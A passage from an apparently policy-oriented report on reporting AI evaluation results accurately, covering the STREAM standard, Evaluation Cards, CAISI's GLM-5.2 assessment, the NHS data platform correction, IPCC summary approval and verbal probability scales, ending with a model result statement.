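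Reed and colleagues also found a case in which a missing detail could have led to a false headline. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as the older o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A minister who cited OpenAI's figures to announce that the newer model was no better at virology would have misled the public, even if the figures were quoted correctly. STREAM asks developers to disclose any such change from the designers' recommended method.

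#### Burden and secrecy

STREAM tries to keep the work light by including a three-page template, and it finds that a few sentences are enough for many of its criteria. But most criteria apply to each test separately, so a report on six tests could need 113 answers, often from a team rushing to finish before a product launch. That much work is reasonable for a claim about biological weapons but excessive for a survey about office software. ISED similarly suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to the risk.

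Some answers would also be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold a sensitive detail if it shares it with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Under ISED's approach, the public gets the least detail, trusted bodies get more, and the developer that has to fix the problem gets the most. Both approaches protect sensitive details while showing readers that something is missing. However, readers have to trust the body that saw the details, and a developer with the right to redact may decide what counts as sensitive.

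### Cards that fill themselves in

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators have rarely adopted earlier reporting forms. Their system instead collects results that others have published and fills in the form automatically. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

The cards mostly show gaps in reporting. For 96.5 per cent of the scores, the published record lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, the results came from a single party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. The paper itself is slightly inconsistent, giving 10 interviews and 101,843 results in its abstract but 12 interviews and 101,955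 results in its introduction.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's guide for officials, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, officials can responsibly report what share of a model's results is fully documented and what share comes from independent evaluators, with the date of the data. They can also say that there are no reported safety evaluations for a model "in the corpus". They should not say "This model is the safest", claim that a model ranks first, or treat a missing value as a low score.

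This advice would help most with claims about who did the testing. For one leading model in the guide, 31 per cent of the results came from its developer and 69 per cent from others. An official who saw that split would be less likely to present a company's figure as an independent finding. But the split doesn't show whether a developer could cut text from an outsider's report. The phrase "in the corpus" is also easy to drop, and without it, "no safety evaluations have been reported" would be false for any model whose reported safety results nobody had added to the database.

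### The layout of the GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has a simpler layout that a press officer could follow. Its scope section names two sources, CAISI's own tests and the results self-reported by the developer, Z.ai. Each main section opens with a small table that puts CAISI's overall judgement, CAISI's results and Z.ai's results in separate rows. Z.ai had published nothing on cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards, and CAISI recorded that instead of leaving the row out.

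CAISI also disclosed details that a reader might need before comparing scores. It statistically estimated one of DeepSeek's scores from a subset of the tasks and marked that score in the table. It noted that its scores on a popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It also reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check its own setup.

The same care in the 2025 DeepSeek announcement would have shown readers that its cost claim came from one American model. CAISI still left its most striking hijacking result out of the executive summary. A good layout helps readers check the summary against the body of the report, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

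### Correcting claims about the NHS data platform

In 2026 members of the public and journalists complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) about NHS England's claims for its Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from hospitals' separate systems. The platform isn't an AI model, but any department that announces the benefits of an AI tool could have the same problem.

NHS England had published figures that compared hospitals' performance before and after they adopted the platform's products. On 6 June 2026 it added the sentence "We cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect" to every section of its methods page that relied on a before-and-after comparison, because the comparisons had not controlled for other variables. NHS England told OSR that it had made the update partly because of numerous freedom of information requests, and that it had already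 described the method on the old page without ever claiming to show causes. OSR welcomed the sentence but understood why many readers saw it as a significant change.

Hospitals without the platform might have improved just as much. The Health Foundation, a health charity, had studied OPTICA, the platform's tool for planning discharges, and its findings appeared to conflict with NHS England's. The UK Statistics Authority passed on NHS England's explanation of the differences in reply to a freedom of information request. NHS England compared each hospital trust with its own past, while the Health Foundation compared trusts that used the tool with trusts that didn't. NHS England also counted days of delay among patients who had stayed at least a week, while the Health Foundation counted occupied beds from the first day. Both sets of figures might be correct, because a tool could shorten the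 longest delays without much changing the total number of occupied beds. The Office for Statistics Regulation investigated how NHS England described the figures, but it did no quantitative analysis of its own and didn't settle whether the tool works.

NHS England made seven commitments:

1. It would put a caveat on the main benefits page, explaining that some figures count actions by staff and others are before-and-after comparisons that can't establish causes.
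2. It would encourage all public communications to label such comparisons and explain what they show about causes.
3. It had commissioned Imperial College to evaluate the platform independently, would invite the Health Foundation's analysts to contribute, and planned to publish the results in a form the public could follow.
4. It would draw attention to changes in its methods when it made them.
5. It would prepare a schedule for publishing the benefits figures for individual trusts.
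6. It would keep looking for ways to use control groups, which is hard because trusts adopted the platform at different times.
7. It would make clear that the organisations using the platform had written the case studies themselves, and that NHS England had not verified them.

Copilot was said to save 43 minutes, a figure that was reportedly an average of success stories. A label like the one promised for case studies would have changed how people read that figure. The promise about public communications is weaker, because NHS England said only that it would "encourage" accurate labels.

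Within the limited scope of its investigation, OSR was satisfied that NHS England's statisticians were independent. But it concluded that they needed a stronger role in what NHS England and the health department tell the public, by working more closely with media teams, other analysts and the civil servants in ministers' private offices. OSR expects NHS England to make sure that any figures ministers cite about the platform are clear and accurate, and it will monitor how ministers use them. It also asked NHS England's head of statistics to report on progress.

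A statistician working with the press office could have caught several errors in the Copilot announcements, such as the note that counted civil servants who had never answered the survey. But OSR intervened in the platform case only after people complained, and it relies on public statements rather than penalties. Problems with the platform claims continued well after the June correction, and in November 2026 NHS England reportedly took down a list of trusts said to benefit from the platform.

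### Line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, settles the wording of its summaries with governments before publication. Scientists write a long report and draft a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments send written comments on the draft. Government delegates then meet the authors for several days and go through the summary line by line. Each sentence needs the delegates' consensus, and the authors check that it is consistent with the report. If delegates can't agree, a smaller group works on the passage with the authors and brings back new wording. Governments accept the long report as a whole rather than line by line.

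This gives scientists a say that the evaluators behind an AI announcement may not have. The scientists see every sentence before it is published and can object if a delegate wants to go beyond the evidence. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a summary that their own delegates approved.

Consensus also gives each government strong bargaining power. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was a lead author on the panel's 2014 chapter on international cooperation. In an open letter that year, he complained that delegates had approved the summary's section on this subject only after almost 75 per cent of the text was removed, because any government could object to what made it uncomfortable. The material stayed in the full chapter, which was public but which few people read.

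If several governments had to agree on the wording of an AI evaluation report, comparisons between countries would probably be cut first. American and Chinese delegates would be very unlikely to agree on a sentence about DeepSeek's safeguards, however good the evidence. National announcements avoid that problem, but the only government approving the wording is the one that wants to make the claim.

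Line-by-line approval also does little about mistakes in the full report. In 2007 the panel published a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim appeared in a chapter of the full report, which delegates hadn't negotiated line by line.

A meeting of that length would be far too long for a press release, but a department could copy its most useful feature with little effort by having the evaluators check each sentence that describes their results. The British release on AI trends made about nine claims that readers could compare with AISI's report, and AISI's researchers could have checked them in less than an hour. The public doesn't know whether anyone asked them to. Ministers could still give their own opinions, as long as they didn't attribute them to the test.

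### Words for uncertainty

The climate panel also gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "likely" means at least 66 per cent. US intelligence agencies have a similar list that assigns different numbers to its terms.

| Climate panel's term | Probability | Nearest US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
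| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The panel has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. A confidence level is not a probability, so scientists could have high confidence that a coin is fair and still give heads a 50 per cent chance.

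Readers don't pick up these meanings on their own. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Participants' estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely than it meant. When the sentences included the numerical range beside the phrase, estimates came closer to the intended meaning in every country.

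In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested where to put the numbers that define a probability term. They gave 924 people statements that used the intelligence agencies' terms. With no explanation of the terms, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time. Adding a link to the full table, or a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the word, did not improve this substantially. Putting the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised it to 66 per cent.

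Defining a word like "probably" in a footnote or a linked report is unlikely to do much for readers of an AI announcement. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, without giving a number. Some readers will have taken that to mean slightly better than even odds, and others nearly certain. A numerical range is only worth adding if the evaluators have a basis for it, because an invented "80–95%" would make a guess look like a measurement.

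A vocabulary for probability also can't clarify words about size, such as "substantially" and "incrementally" in the two British letters about Claude Mythos Preview. Both letters would have been clearer if they had included AISI's count of the simulated attacks the model completed.

### Evidence for the longer formats

Medicine has the best evidence on reporting checklists. Its main checklist for clinical trials is CONSORT, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent for STREAM. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared journals on 27 measures of complete reporting in a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, which covered more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of the measures, but only 5 of the differences were statistically significant. Better journals may also be more likely to endorse a checklist, so the checklist may not explain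 all of the improvement.

These studies measured whether papers included the right details, not whether press releases then described them correctly. The randomised trial of health press releases came closer to that question, but corrected wording had only a small effect on news headlines. Its most useful result for designing a format is that journalists almost never added a caveat the press release had left out, though this is only a correlation.

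Nothing comparable exists for AI. Reed and colleagues found gaps in reports that predated STREAM, so they couldn't show that the standard improves reporting. CAISI's claims became more careful after 2025, but it also tested different models and stopped quoting a cabinet secretary, so nobody can tell how much its new format helped. Researchers could easily test a format by giving press officers the same report with and without a short result statement and comparing the releases they write.

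### Readers with a minute to spare

A technical report needs a short summary because some readers may never open the full report. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the research organisation RAND, Wei warns evaluators that a policymaker may have "like a minute" for a one-page summary. He recommends an executive summary that connects the score to a specific risk and to something the policymaker can do about it.

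Connecting a result to a risk is sensible, because a bare number means little to most people. But evaluators are most likely to go beyond their measurements when they make that connection. Wei also advises choosing tests by whether a result would prompt policymakers to act. This makes research more useful to policymakers, but the results they see won't be a fair sample of what AI can and can't do.

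A minute is enough for about 200 words, which is more than a result statement needs. The following example uses GLM-5.2's score on one of CAISI's tests, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve hidden text.

| Point of comparison | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department |
| What did they test? | Whether GLM-5.2 could solve hacking exercises |
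| On what sample, and under what conditions? | 285 exercises, with the same computing budget for each model |
| Compared with what? | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with some of its public safeguards switched off |
| With what stated limits? | CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Z.ai's online service might give different results |

Those answers fit in a short paragraph:

> The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 285 hacking exercises. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 45). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent (65 to 76) with the same computing budget, but without some of the public version's safeguards. The center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Z.ai's online service might give different results. The test does not show that GLM-5.2 could break into 39 per cent of real computer systems.

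CAISI published standard errors of 2.9 and 2.7 points, and the intervals extend about two standard errors on each side of the scores. The statement leaves out DeepSeek's score of 32 per cent because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the exercises, and it would look like a full measurement beside the other two figures.

The final sentence rules out the misreading that a hurried writer is most likely to make. A general warning such as "results should be interpreted with caution" wouldn't help a journalist see which headline to avoid. For the NHS Copilot figure, the right sentence would have been "This does not show how much time a typical member of staff would save."

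A minister's quotation is shorter than the full statement but can still include the evaluator, the sample, the comparison and a limitation: "Our testers found that GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of 285 hacking exercises, against 71 per cent for a leading American model, but exercises are not real attacks." It omits the intervals, the safeguards and the point about servers, so it should appear in the same release as the full statement.
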